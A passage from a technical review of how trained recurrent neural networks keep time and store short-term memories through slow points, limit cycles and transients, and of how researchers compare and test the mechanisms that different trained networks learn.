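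Dinc and colleagues then trained networks of 100 tanh units with a recurrent matrix of rank one, whose dynamics reduce to a single variable. The delay was 100 ms, ten times the units' time constant. With a low learning rate, the network developed a slow region without changing its number of fixed points. The error oscillated near the minimum, as in the one-parameter model, but the network eventually escaped by making the slow region more sharply curved, which that model can't do. With a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred, the gradient fell almost to zero and the network never recovered.

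Networks of higher rank, which have more trainable directions, were easier to train. In tests with ranks from 1 to 100, the few networks that still learned at a high learning rate mostly had rank 10 or more, although rank 1 is enough to solve the task. Training was also easier when the output changed gradually around its threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1, because a wrong answer then still produces some gradient.

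When the network also had to remember which of two cues it had received, memory and timing emerged at different stages of training. A rank-two network first developed two attractors, one for each answer. At that stage, it distinguished the cues correctly but answered too early. The error fell a second time when the network developed a slow region on the way to each attractor, which delayed the answer. A full-rank network that Dinc and colleagues examined used such a region for only one of the cues. For the other, its activity followed a curved path long enough to delay the response.

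### Slow points or part of a cycle

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied when a network develops slow points and when it develops a limit cycle. They began with the same task of switching the output on after a delay, and nothing constrained the output after the response period. The networks had 100 units and recurrent matrices of rank two, so the whole flow can be plotted in a plane, which removes the need for a search that might miss some fixed points.

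Both mechanisms solved the task. With a delay of 75 ms and a response of 50 ms, moderate to high learning rates led to limit cycles, and the lowest rates led to slow points. During the trial the two kinds of network were hard to tell apart, because both produced the right output and their units became active one after another. They differed only after the trial, when the networks with slow points settled into constant activity and those with a limit cycle kept repeating the same sequence.

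One network, with a delay of 150 ms and a learning rate of 0.01, changed its mechanism during training, although the task stayed the same. After the first large drop in error, it had a line of slow points leading to a stable fixed point. The line gradually bent into a curve and became a limit cycle by the end of training. Someone analyzing the network halfway through training would therefore have found a different mechanism from the one at the end.

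To explain why cycles take over, Kurtkaya and colleagues compared slow passage with a model that moves around a circle at $r$ turns per unit of time. Its output is 0 during the first half of each turn and 1 during the second, so the delay is half a turn, or $1/(2r)$. This model has a no-learning zone too, but a wider margin around the solution:

| | Slow passage | Half a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ | $1/(2r)$ |
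| $r$ for a delay of 100 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |
| Largest learning rate if the response lasts as long as the delay $T$ | $9.1\,T^{-4}$ | $0.042\,T^{-2}$ |
| Largest learning rate if the response $R$ is much shorter than $T$ | $24R\,T^{-5}$ | $0.25R\,T^{-3}$ |

When the delay and response are equally long, the two learning-rate limits are equal at a delay of about 15 time constants. For shorter delays, the limit is higher for slow passage. At a delay of 100 time constants, the limit for the cycle is about 46 times the limit for slow passage.

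These powers depend on which quantity training adjusts. If training adjusted $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$, the delay in the slow-passage model would also be inversely proportional to the trained parameter, and its limit would also fall as $T^{-2}$. The comparison therefore assumes that $r$ shifts in proportion to changes in the weights. Dinc and colleagues show that this holds for small changes near a slow region, so the assumption is reasonable, but the crossing point at 15 time constants isn't a prediction for real networks.

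In the larger test, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained over 35,000 full-rank networks on delayed cue discrimination, using different delays and learning rates. In this task, one of two cues appears for 30 ms, and after a delay the network has 50 ms to respond on the matching output channel. Slow points appeared mainly at short delays and low learning rates. Limit cycles became more common as either increased, and beyond a certain boundary the networks failed to learn.

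In this first version of the study, the largest usable learning rate fell with the delay as approximately $T^{-2.40}$, so doubling the delay reduced it about fivefold. This exponent lies between the −2 and −3 that the circle model predicts. When the task included an additional period after the response, in which the output had to return to zero, the exponent was −1.57. Kurtkaya and colleagues later extended the study to approximately 80,000 networks and found exponents of about −2.7 for both tasks, which supports the steep decline but not the difference between the tasks. The decline also seems to result from waiting rather than from trial length itself. In 8,000 networks that could respond as soon as the cue appeared, the length of the response window had little effect on learning.

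There were too many networks to classify by hand, so a program let each successful network run on after the trial for as long as the trial had lasted. If the standard deviation of the network's activity in this period was at least 0.1, the program classified it as a limit cycle, and otherwise as slow points. This test separates networks whose activity keeps changing from those whose activity settles, but it doesn't check that the activity repeats, so it could count a slowly decaying spiral as a limit cycle. It could also count networks that held the cue at an ordinary fixed point as slow points.

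### Thirty milliseconds after the response

The mechanism a network learns also depends on the task. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained rank-two networks on a task with a 30 ms delay and a 10 ms response, then added a 30 ms period after the response in which the output had to be 0 again. The networks typically ended at a stable fixed point without this period, but most learned a limit cycle when it was included. Similarly, in full-rank networks, slow-point solutions disappeared once the task included a period after the response.

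Geometry probably explains much of this. The output now has to go from low to high and back to low. Without further input, a state moving along a line can't turn around, so once it crosses the threshold it stays on the high side. It needs a second dimension to circle back. It could then stop at a fixed point on the low side, which would also satisfy the task, but a path that has already come most of the way round needs little change to close into a cycle.

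Kurtkaya and colleagues conclude that a mechanism found in a trained network may reflect a seemingly minor detail of the experiment, like the extra 30 ms, and not the memory problem that the experiment was designed to study. Animal experiments include many such details, such as whether the animal gets its reward at once or has to wait briefly after responding.

Oscillation is less surprising when the task is periodic. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for marking every fourth frame of a video. The agent's memory was a gated recurrent layer of 256 units, whose first principal component explained 56% of the variance and oscillated with a period of four frames. The units with the greatest influence on the marking action oscillated most strongly. The agent also kept time while watching a blank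 video, so the rhythm did not come from the images. However, any agent that acts every four frames must have some activity with that period, and the episodes contained only five intervals, which is too few to distinguish a limit cycle from a slowly decaying oscillation.

### Long transients and the size of the network

A network can also keep time by producing a different pattern of activity at each moment, without slowing down. The simplest example is a chain of units in which each passes its activity to the next at every step. A pulse that enters the first unit reaches the twentieth 19 steps later, and a readout of the twentieth unit alone reproduces the pulse. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves* describes a less orderly network. Its connections start out strong and random, which makes its activity chaotic, and training adjusts them until a chosen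 trajectory attracts nearby states. The network then follows the same complicated path on every trial despite noise.

Such a path tracks time very well but is poorly suited to storing a memory. In the stabilised random network that Cueva and colleagues simulated, the activity kept entering new dimensions of state space. They could decode the time from it with high precision, but a linear classifier trained to read the remembered stimulus at a few moments performed close to chance at other moments. In networks trained by backpropagation, the activity had few dimensions, and a classifier trained at a few moments also worked at others. Most of these networks' information about time came from steady ramps in activity. After Cueva and colleagues subtracted the best-fitting straight line from each unit's average activity, they could hardly decode the time at all.

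Jarne and Laje measured the longest delay a small network can learn, using their delayed-copy task, which every 50-unit network had learned at 20 ms. The trained networks responded correctly even if the pulse came earlier or later than in training. For longer delays, Jarne and Laje trained 20 networks per setting and averaged the distance between output and target. An average of 1 means that every network succeeded, and 1.8 means that almost none did. The average rose with the delay and reached its worst value at around 120 ms. They then fixed the delay at 150 ms and increased the number of units. Performance improved up to about 200 units, and larger networks did no better.

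Jarne and Laje attribute the limit to vanishing gradients. If each step backwards multiplies the gradient by 0.95, 36% of it remains after 20 steps but only 0.2% after 120. This explains why long delays are harder to train, but it is less clear why extra units should help. They may provide more ways to solve the task, as the higher ranks did in the study of slow regions, or they may provide storage. A linear network that has to reproduce an arbitrary signal $n$ steps later needs at least $n$ units, because it must hold the last $n$ values at once. With one-millisecond steps, a delay of 150 ms would take 150 units, not far from the 200 at which performance levelled off. This may be a coincidence, since a network that expects a pulse of a known shape doesn't have to store every value. Examining the hidden activity would help to test the storage explanation, because a network that works like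 a chain should use far more dimensions than one with a slow point.

### One network, many intervals

The networks described so far each learned one delay. Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks of 256 units to measure an interval and reproduce it. Two pulses mark an interval of 600 to 1,200 ms. After a waiting period of variable length, the network receives a start signal and must respond when the same interval has passed since that signal. The networks used a different method for each step: measuring the interval, storing it and reproducing it.

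While measuring the interval between two pulses, the network followed almost the same trajectory on every trial, regardless of the interval's length. The second pulse stopped it at a point on this trajectory that indicated the elapsed time. During the wait that followed, the state slowed down and ended on a nearly straight line, at a position proportional to the interval. The first principal component held 90% of the variance. Neighbouring trajectories neither converged nor moved apart, so the line worked approximately like a line of fixed points, and the network could hold the interval as a position without continuing to keep time.

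After the start signal, the position determined how fast the network's state moved. The trajectories for different intervals had similar shapes, but the state moved along them more slowly when the interval was longer. In the three dimensions where this stretching in time was clearest, the average speed was inversely proportional to the interval, so the state moved half as fast for 1,200 ms as for 600 ms. These dimensions accounted for only about 40% of the variance. Bi and Zhou also found directions in which the activity did not stretch but its average level changed linearly with the interval.

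That constant level could control the speed. It does in the tanh unit above, where lowering the constant input from 0.60 to 0.54 increases the passage time from about 14 to 44 time units. The review *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* describes a trained network in which one input starts the interval with a brief pulse, and another stays constant and sets the speed of all the units together. The same fixed weights can then produce every interval, much as one set of weights produced all 51 sine waves. Bi and Zhou's network has to generate the constant signal itself, from its memory of the first interval.

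A network can stretch an interval by moving its state more slowly. *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks* points out that the state can also keep its speed and follow a wider, longer curve. On a circle, either halving the speed or doubling the radius doubles the time per turn. Two trajectories with the same shape in a plot may therefore differ in speed, length or both, so researchers have to measure speed and length in the full state space.

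The networks used the same method to compare two intervals. During the second interval, the state moved towards a critical point at a speed set by the first, so that it arrived after a time equal to the first interval. If the second interval ended before then, it was the shorter one. Once the state had passed the critical point, the second interval had to be the longer one, so the network no longer needed to keep time.

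### Memories that last only as long as the task

Slow motion can also hold a memory when the task doesn't ask for timing at all. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns separated by a delay. To identify the mechanism, they stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input:

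| What happened without further input | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The state stayed where it was, at a fixed point that held the memory | 703 | 46% |
| The state drifted to a different fixed point, whatever the pattern had been | 534 | 35% |
| The state went to a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| The state went to a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the pattern | 105 | 7% |

In the second group, the memory lay on a *slow manifold*, a surface of slow motion like the sheet in the moving-average network. The eigenvalues at the final fixed point confirmed this, since many were close to the border between decay and growth. These networks worked with delays up to twice as long as those in training, but at longer delays the memory faded and performance gradually declined. The networks with a separate fixed point for each memory worked just as well after five times the usual delay.

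The forgetful networks coped much better with a noisy first pattern. Ghazizadeh and Ching found that noise in the stimulus could build up and carry a network with several attractors into the wrong basin, where it kept the wrong memory. This is consistent with the usual view that attractors protect a memory, because a basin corrects disturbances that arrive after the state has settled but preserves an error made while the pattern is still coming in. Strong random feedback from the output before training favoured separate fixed points, while weaker feedback favoured slow manifolds and cycles.

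A network can store a memory in the amplitude of an oscillation. In *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021) trained 256-unit networks to decide which of two noisy sine waves, separated by about 30 units of time, had the higher frequency. During the delay, the activity oscillated with a slowly growing amplitude. The higher the first wave's frequency, the smaller the amplitude was by the end of the delay. The first wave's phase, which is irrelevant to the task, affected only the state's position around the cycle. The second wave then pushed the state up or down along a direction outside the plane of the oscillation, depending on the amplitude.

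When Ichikawa and Kaneko left out the second wave, every trajectory eventually reached the same limit cycle, erasing the memory of the first frequency. A search only for attractors would therefore miss the memory. The oscillation has to grow slowly for its original size to stay readable during the delay. In the simple oscillator from the previous section, with $\mu = 0.002$, a small oscillation grows by only 6% in 30 units of time. After 1,000 units near the cycle, any difference in amplitude has shrunk to about 2% of its initial value. In the trained networks, convergence took roughly a dozen times as long as the first signal and the delay together, and it became slower during training as accuracy improved.

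## Whether networks trained on the same task share a mechanism

Some tasks have more than one solution. Ghazizadeh and Ching found four mechanisms among networks trained on the same memory task, and the two AND networks of Jarne and Laje keep their outputs low in different ways. Flip-flop networks are much more alike, and most of them store their memories at the corners of a cube. An explanation of one trained network applies to other networks, or to a brain, only if they share its mechanism, and whether they do depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism.

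### Four ways to be the same

Two networks can match in any of these respects:

- They give the same outputs on the task.
- Their activity has the same geometry, so that rotating or stretching one network's states produces the other's.
- They have the same arrangement of fixed points, with the same transitions between them.
- They have the same weights, apart from the numbering of the units.

Networks with identical outputs and activity can still have different fixed points and weights. Take two discrete-time networks of two tanh units each, with the recurrent weights

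$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both units start at zero and always receive the same input, their activities stay equal, and each unit in either network follows $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + \text{input})$. We therefore cannot tell the networks apart from recordings made during such a task. But network A has nine fixed points, while network B has only three, because its units receive the same total and must settle at the same value. To distinguish them, we can let both networks rest at $(0.96, 0.96)$ and then move the second unit to −0.5. Network A settles at $(0.96, -0.96)$, while network B returns to $(0.96, 0.96)$.

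Weights are hard to compare because many weight matrices describe the same network. Renumbering 50 units can produce about $3 \times 10^{64}$ different matrices. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of all its connections except its self-connection reverses the sign of that unit's activity and leaves the other units and the output unchanged.

### Comparing the geometry of 2,880 networks

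Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made the largest comparison of architectures in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They compared the plain recurrent network with three gated ones (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), which have extra units that control how much of the old state to keep. They combined each architecture with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, for a total of 96 configurations. They searched for good learning settings for each configuration separately and trained each one from 30 random starts, which produced 2,880 networks per task.

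The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine wave and context-dependent integration. In the integration task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must report the running total of the signal the cue selects. LSTMs with ReLUs did not learn the sine wave well, so they were left out of the analysis of that task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the geometry of pairs of networks using *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). They gave both networks the same inputs and reduced each network's activity to the principal components that hold about 95% of its variance. SVCCA then finds a weighted sum of each network's components so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The distance between the networks is 1 minus the average correlation.

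If one network's activity traces the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and another's traces the ellipse $(3\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, both correlations are 1 and the distance is 0, because stretching doesn't affect SVCCA. If a third network's activity traces the figure of eight $(\cos\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, its first coordinate matches the circle's, but its second is uncorrelated with both of the circle's coordinates. The average correlation and the distance are then both ½, although all three networks could have the same output, $\cos\theta$.

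By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. A related measure, centred kernel alignment, which gives more weight to directions with more variance, produced similar clusters.

SVCCA can also give a high similarity score to networks that do not perform the same computation. On the integration task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, probably because even an untrained network's activity reflects its input. SVCCA, like PCA, ignores the order of events.

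### Comparing the transitions between fixed points

To compare mechanisms more directly, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each flip-flop network into a graph. After the usual search for fixed points, they started the network near each one 100 times and recorded where it went. Each node in the graph is a fixed point, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one point to another. This graph shows where the network goes by itself, whereas the graphs of Ceni and colleagues show which pushes can change a memory.

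For the single bistable unit, with its fixed points in the order low, middle and high, the probabilities are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is the same for every recurrent weight above 1, although the positions of the outer points vary. In the ideal 3-bit cube, a trajectory that starts near the midpoint of an edge goes to each end of that edge with probability ½. One that starts near the centre of a face goes to each of the face's four corners with probability ¼, and one that starts near the cube's centre goes to each of the eight corners with probability ⅛.

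Maheswaranathan and colleagues ordered each network's fixed points by their outputs and measured the distance between the networks' matrices. The flip-flop graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. A representative network had eight stable points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, as in the ideal cube.

The sine-wave networks also shared the mechanism that Sussillo and Barak had found, in which a weakly unstable fixed point lies inside each orbit. The frequency predicted at that point differed slightly but systematically between architectures.

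The agreement was weaker for integration. All the networks had an approximate line of fixed points, but the graphs of these lines still clustered by activation function. The plain networks integrated the signal along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks had many eigenvalues close to 1 and integrated it along several directions.

The comparison of graphs has a selection problem. Matrices can be subtracted only if they have the same size, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. They report that this removed less than 10% of the networks, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism because the networks were so varied. But the discarded networks are the ones most likely to work differently, so the small distances between graphs only describe networks that were already alike in one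 important respect, their number of fixed points.

Ten per cent of 2,880 is 288 networks, enough to include every network from nine of the 96 configurations. If the discarded networks were concentrated in a few configurations, the result would not hold for every configuration. Some may also have been ordinary networks in which the search missed a saddle. Sussillo and Barak's original flip-flop network has redundant saddles, so it would probably have been discarded too.

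### Different solutions from the same settings

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They began with a network of two tanh units and four weights, whose state had to move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in 10 units of time. Training from 10,000 random sets of initial weights produced some networks with a stable fixed point near the target, others with a limit cycle near it, and others that passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

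They also analysed a linear version, which shows why such different solutions can exist. Let $x(t+1) = Wx(t)$, and require the state to go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in two steps. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix},$$

this means $a^2 + bc = 0$ and $c(a + d) = 1$. These three networks all satisfy both equations:

| $a, b, c, d$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
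| 0, 0, 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stays there |
| 0, 0, 2, 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | decays to zero |
| 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | keeps rotating |

Any $a$ and any nonzero $c$ give a solution if $b = -a^2/c$ and $d = 1/c - a$. Gradually changing $a$ and $c$ can therefore turn any of the three networks into any other, with every network along the way also solving the task. But $c$ can't be zero, so no continuous path of solutions connects those with a negative $c$ to those with a positive $c$. Turner and colleagues likewise found that some solutions for the tanh network formed a continuous surface, with a bifurcation running across it, while others formed separate groups.

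They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three tasks, with 20 to 50 units and otherwise the same settings. In the interval reproduction task, a Ready pulse and a Set pulse mark an interval of 20 to 50 steps, and the network must respond the same number of steps after Set.

One network used different regions of state space before and after the Set pulse. Another used the same path before and after the pulse: its state moved directly towards the response after the Ready pulse, and the Set pulse shifted it to another point on that path, from which reaching the response took as long as the interval. Both networks gave the right output in training, but when the interval was too long, the second responded before the Set pulse arrived.

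SVCCA and fixed-point analysis are poorly suited to such tasks, which depend mostly on transient activity. Turner and colleagues instead ran the networks for long periods with various inputs and merged states that had the same output, past and future. For interval reproduction, four of the resulting graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks. A classifier could partly predict a network's type from its activity during training trials, but it confused two types that differed only in what happened after the response.

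The two studies agree on context-dependent integration, the one task they share. When Turner and colleagues tested it, the networks differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that the 2019 tasks produced more uniform solutions because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three tasks require one only at the end of the trial. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results on delays, where requiring a short silence after the response changed the mechanism most networks learned.

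### Measuring and controlling the variety

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on the flip-flop, the sine wave, delayed discrimination (comparing two pulses separated by a delay) and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction). Each condition had 50 networks, and they measured variety in three ways:

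- For behaviour, they made the trials or delays twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they used *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), which fits a linear rule for how each network's recent activity predicts its next activity, then finds the rotation or reflection that makes two networks' rules as similar as possible.
- For weights, they measured the distance between the recurrent matrices after renumbering the units to make it as small as possible.

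If two networks rotate in a plane by $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ per step in the same direction, the DSA distance between them is $2\sqrt2\,|\sin((\theta_1 - \theta_2)/2)|$. This distance is about 0.17 for cycles of 33 and 20 steps, and 0.27 between the 33-step cycle and a network that holds its state. The distance between holding a state and oscillating is therefore not much larger than the distance between two oscillations with different periods, so an average DSA distance does not show how many distinct mechanisms there are.

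The main results were as follows:

| What increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Number of units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for high rank or many connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Adding independent channels, such as more bits in the flip-flop, made the tasks more complex. In delayed discrimination, a longer delay or a second required output did the same. This supports the idea that a harder task leaves fewer workable mechanisms.

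*Feature learning* means that training substantially changes a network's internal activity instead of mostly reusing the random activity it starts with. Harder tasks cause more of it. As feature learning increases, each network keeps less of its random starting dynamics, so the networks' dynamics become more alike, but their weights move further from their different starting points. Networks with more feature learning also fitted the training trials more closely but differed more from one another on longer trials. Huang, Singh and colleagues do not yet know why networks with similar dynamics during training can behave differently outside it.

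The effect of size holds only when the strength of feature learning is kept constant. Under ordinary training, larger networks tend to change their internal activity less, which can make their dynamics vary more from one network to another.

The weight distances probably overstate how different the networks are, because the measure allows for renumbering the units but not for reversing their signs. Reversing the sign of one unit in network B above gives a network that works identically, but the measured distance between the two is 2.8.

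### Why ordinary training favours simple solutions

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, trained networks on two tasks at once, with separate inputs and outputs for each. In one version, each trial involved a single task and the other task's output didn't count. The two tasks usually shared an attractor, and in nearly all networks a linear classifier could not separate the network's activity on one task from its activity on the other. In another version, the output for the inactive task had to be zero, and the networks developed separate attractors. Turner and Barak call this tendency to use the simplest sufficient dynamics the *simplicity bias*.

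They explain it by the order in which attractors appear. At first, zero is the only attractor, and all activity decays towards it. Training on the first task pushes an eigenvalue out of the unit circle, and new attractors appear away from zero. Inputs from the second task then lead to the same attractors. If different positions on or near them are enough to produce the second task's outputs, the error falls without a new attractor. The gradient for the recurrent weights strengthens this effect because it is a sum of products of error signals and hidden states, so training mostly changes how the network responds to activity it already produces.

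Turner and Barak observed this in rank-two networks that had to store two bits. The eigenvalues left the unit circle one after the other, and the error dropped each time. In networks that stored two to six bits, the number of eigenvalues outside the circle grew with the number of bits, except when the bits could share an attractor.

Despite the bias, more complicated solutions can be stable under training. When Turner and Barak took networks with separate attractors and retrained them, with added noise, on the version of the task that allows sharing, the attractors stayed separate. Which solution a network uses therefore depends on the path training took.

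*KPFlow* (2025) attributes the convergence on low-dimensional solutions, which it calls *dynamic collapse*, to how weight changes translate into activity changes. In all the networks it examined, this step restricted activity changes to a few dimensions. With larger initial recurrent weights, the restriction was weaker and training was faster.

### Flip-flops without stable memory states

If training favours one solution, agreement among trained networks does not show that the task requires it. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for other solutions by penalising similarity between networks. They first trained an ordinary network of 128 units, then a second with an extra error term that grew with how well its activity could linearly predict the first network's activity. They penalised a third network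 for resembling either of the first two. The penalty ignored activity that affects the output, because networks that solve the same task must share it.

It matters which network's activity is used to predict the other's. Suppose the ordinary network's activity is a single variable $a$, and the new network has $a$ in one unit and unrelated noise with 100 times the variance in another. The ordinary network then predicts only about 1% of the new network's variance, even though the new network has copied its solution and added noise. The new network predicts the ordinary network's activity perfectly, so the penalty detects the copy when the prediction runs in this direction.

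For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks from different random starts. Their activity on the 3-bit flip-flop was perfectly predictable from one network to another, and the network they took as a reference had the usual cube of stable fixed points. The penalised networks were different:

| Network | Fixed points | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | stable at all eight memories | settles at the corners of a cube |
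| First alternative | none that stabilise a memory; two groups of unstable points, with saddles between them | oscillates |
| Second alternative | one at each memory, but all unstable | oscillates |

Qian and Pehlevan describe the alternatives' outputs as slightly but noticeably imperfect. Most networks performed almost identically across noise levels and trial lengths. The second alternative had a moderate but significant advantage when noise was high. Ordinary networks were generally better under the conditions they had trained on.

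Unstable memories may work partly because of the task's timing. Each line carries a pulse about every ten steps, or two time constants, and only about 0.5% of waits exceed 50 steps, so a bit rarely has to last long before a new pulse replaces or refreshes it. Longer trials test long memories only if the pulses also become rarer. A run with no pulses would show how long the alternatives can hold a memory.

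One objection is that these solutions are artificial, since the penalty forces the networks away from what they would otherwise learn. Qian and Pehlevan discuss a version of this objection for context-dependent integration. Brain recordings during this task show stable, linearly readable signals, which ordinary networks also produce but the penalised ones do not. They reply that researchers also need unrealistic solutions to find out when and why simple ones resemble the brain. They also suggest that a network could contain one population of each kind, which might make it more robust while keeping its overall activity realistic.

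The reply reasonably defends the method as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't justify treating the solutions as models of the brain. However artificial the training, one working network without stable fixed points is enough to show that a flip-flop doesn't need them, at least for memories this short. The networks in the opening section that lost their fixed points through gradual changes in the weights support the same conclusion by a different method.

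### Connectivity that activity does not reveal

Even networks with the same dynamics can differ in how they will learn. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*, by Ger and Barak, shows this for networks with a rank-one recurrent matrix. In the linear case,

$$\dot h = -h + \frac1N\, u\,(v \cdot h) + m\,x, \qquad y = \frac1N\, z \cdot h .$$

The activity stays in the plane spanned by $m$ and $u$. Its two coordinates in that plane and the output depend on only four overlaps: $z \cdot m$, $z \cdot u$, $v \cdot m$ and $v \cdot u$. Learning also depends on six other quantities, which Ger and Barak call *loss-invisible*: $m \cdot u$, $z \cdot v$ and the lengths of the four vectors.

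Two units can behave identically but learn at different rates. If a unit's recurrent weight is the product $w = uv$ and training adjusts $u$ and $v$, gradient descent changes $w$ at a rate of $-(u^2 + v^2)\,dL/dw$, where $L$ is the error. The weight is 1 both when $u = v = 1$ and when $u = 4$ and $v = 0.25$, so the unit behaves the same way, but it learns about eight times as fast in the second case.

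Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Their outputs and activity coordinates were identical, even with noise added to the input. When training began, one network's error plateaued and the other's did not. Recording all the units could reveal part of the difference before training, because the lengths of $m$ and $u$ and the angle between them affect the distances between hidden states, but the length of $v$ does not affect the activity.

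In nonlinear networks, the lengths of $m$ and $u$ and their overlap also affect the output, because they determine how strongly the units saturate. The remaining invisible quantities can retain information about earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks, trained one of each pair on a flip-flop and the other on integration, and then trained both on the same third task. After they added a little noise to the overlaps, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the invisible overlaps, but performed at chance when given the visible ones. The simulations used equations for the ten overlaps rather than full networks, and these equations assume that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution.

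The result also depends on training $u$ and $v$ separately. If training adjusts the single unit's weight $w$ directly, the eightfold difference disappears. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) tested which parts of an unrestricted weight matrix matter by rewriting the matrix in triangular form and then removing groups of connections. Removing one group raised the error by 0.09 in flip-flop networks and by 1.7 in sine-wave networks. No group was safe to remove in every case, and the effects also varied between networks trained on the same task.

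### What the agreement depends on

For the flip-flop, the results are consistent when stable states, geometry and weights are compared separately. Ordinary training nearly always produces eight stable states with saddles between them. Their geometry depends on the architecture and activation function, but hardly on the random initial weights. Qian and Pehlevan's 40 ordinary networks had identical architectures, and their activity matched even though the scale of their initial weights varied 150-fold. The weights differ from network to network.

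The starting weights matter more when a task leaves the network free for part of the trial or allows several internal arrangements. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the units that carried the theta rhythm were relatively separate from the others in most training runs, but how the other three rhythms shared units depended on the starting weights. Architecture can also affect which mechanisms appear. None of Turner and colleagues' 400 plain networks used the solution to interval reproduction that was most common in GRU networks.

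The training method can shape a network's mechanism as much as the task does. The learning rate influences whether a network times a delay with slow points or a limit cycle, and penalties on activity and weights favour different ways of storing a value, as Qian and Pehlevan found in their later study. Agreement among networks trained by the same method may therefore reflect the method. This especially complicates comparisons with the brain, which probably does not learn by backpropagation through time.

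If ten networks trained from different random starts all use the same mechanism, another mechanism could still occur in up to 26% of training runs, at 95% confidence. With 40 networks, the limit falls to 7%. These limits apply only to networks trained in the same way, and a different optimiser, penalty or trial structure could produce another mechanism.

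## Testing whether the structure found explains the behaviour

A network can have a fixed point that plays no part in its task. The single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 works as an OR gate if it starts at zero and receives only positive pulses. It also has an attractor at −0.96, which a search for fixed points can find but no trial reaches. Replacing the tanh's negative outputs with zero would remove this attractor without changing the unit's output on any trial.

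A list of fixed points describes a network, but it explains the network's behaviour only if the behaviour depends on those points. One test is to build a simpler model from the proposed mechanism and see whether it behaves like the original. If it does, the mechanism would be enough to produce the behaviour. A stronger test is to change the original network and check whether its behaviour changes as it should if the mechanism is right. Comparing the network with untrained ones and testing it in unfamiliar conditions help to rule out other explanations.

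### Replacing the network with local linear systems

If the Jacobians at the slow points explain a network, a model made only of those Jacobians should behave like it. Sussillo and Barak tested this with their moving-average network, which stores the heights of the last two pulses on a sheet of slow points. At each time step, their model found the nearest of 2,000 slow points to the current state and updated the state using the linearised equation at that point. The model needed no fitting, because the Jacobians follow from the trained weights. The slow points had $q$ just below $10^{-10}$. A stricter threshold would have given better linear approximations but covered less of the sheet.

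After each new pulse, the network has to make two transfers: the last height becomes the older one, and the new height becomes the last one. The mean squared difference between the stand-in and the network was 0.074 for the first transfer and 0.0067 for the second, or typical deviations of 0.27 and 0.08 for pulse heights between −1 and 1. The stand-in therefore stored the new height fairly accurately but the older one only roughly.

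The full network ran during the one-second pulse, and the stand-in replaced it for the next 20 seconds. The test therefore covers how the state settles back onto the sheet, but not how the pulse pushes it off the sheet while the new height enters the memory.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* used an easier test. At every word, its linear approximation of the network started from the true hidden state and predicted only the next one, with an error of about 10% of the state's length. When the approximation ran by itself, the errors accumulated, and it classified reviews much worse than the original network. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the original, so the task didn't require much nonlinearity, and the approximation's small errors caused the poor performance.

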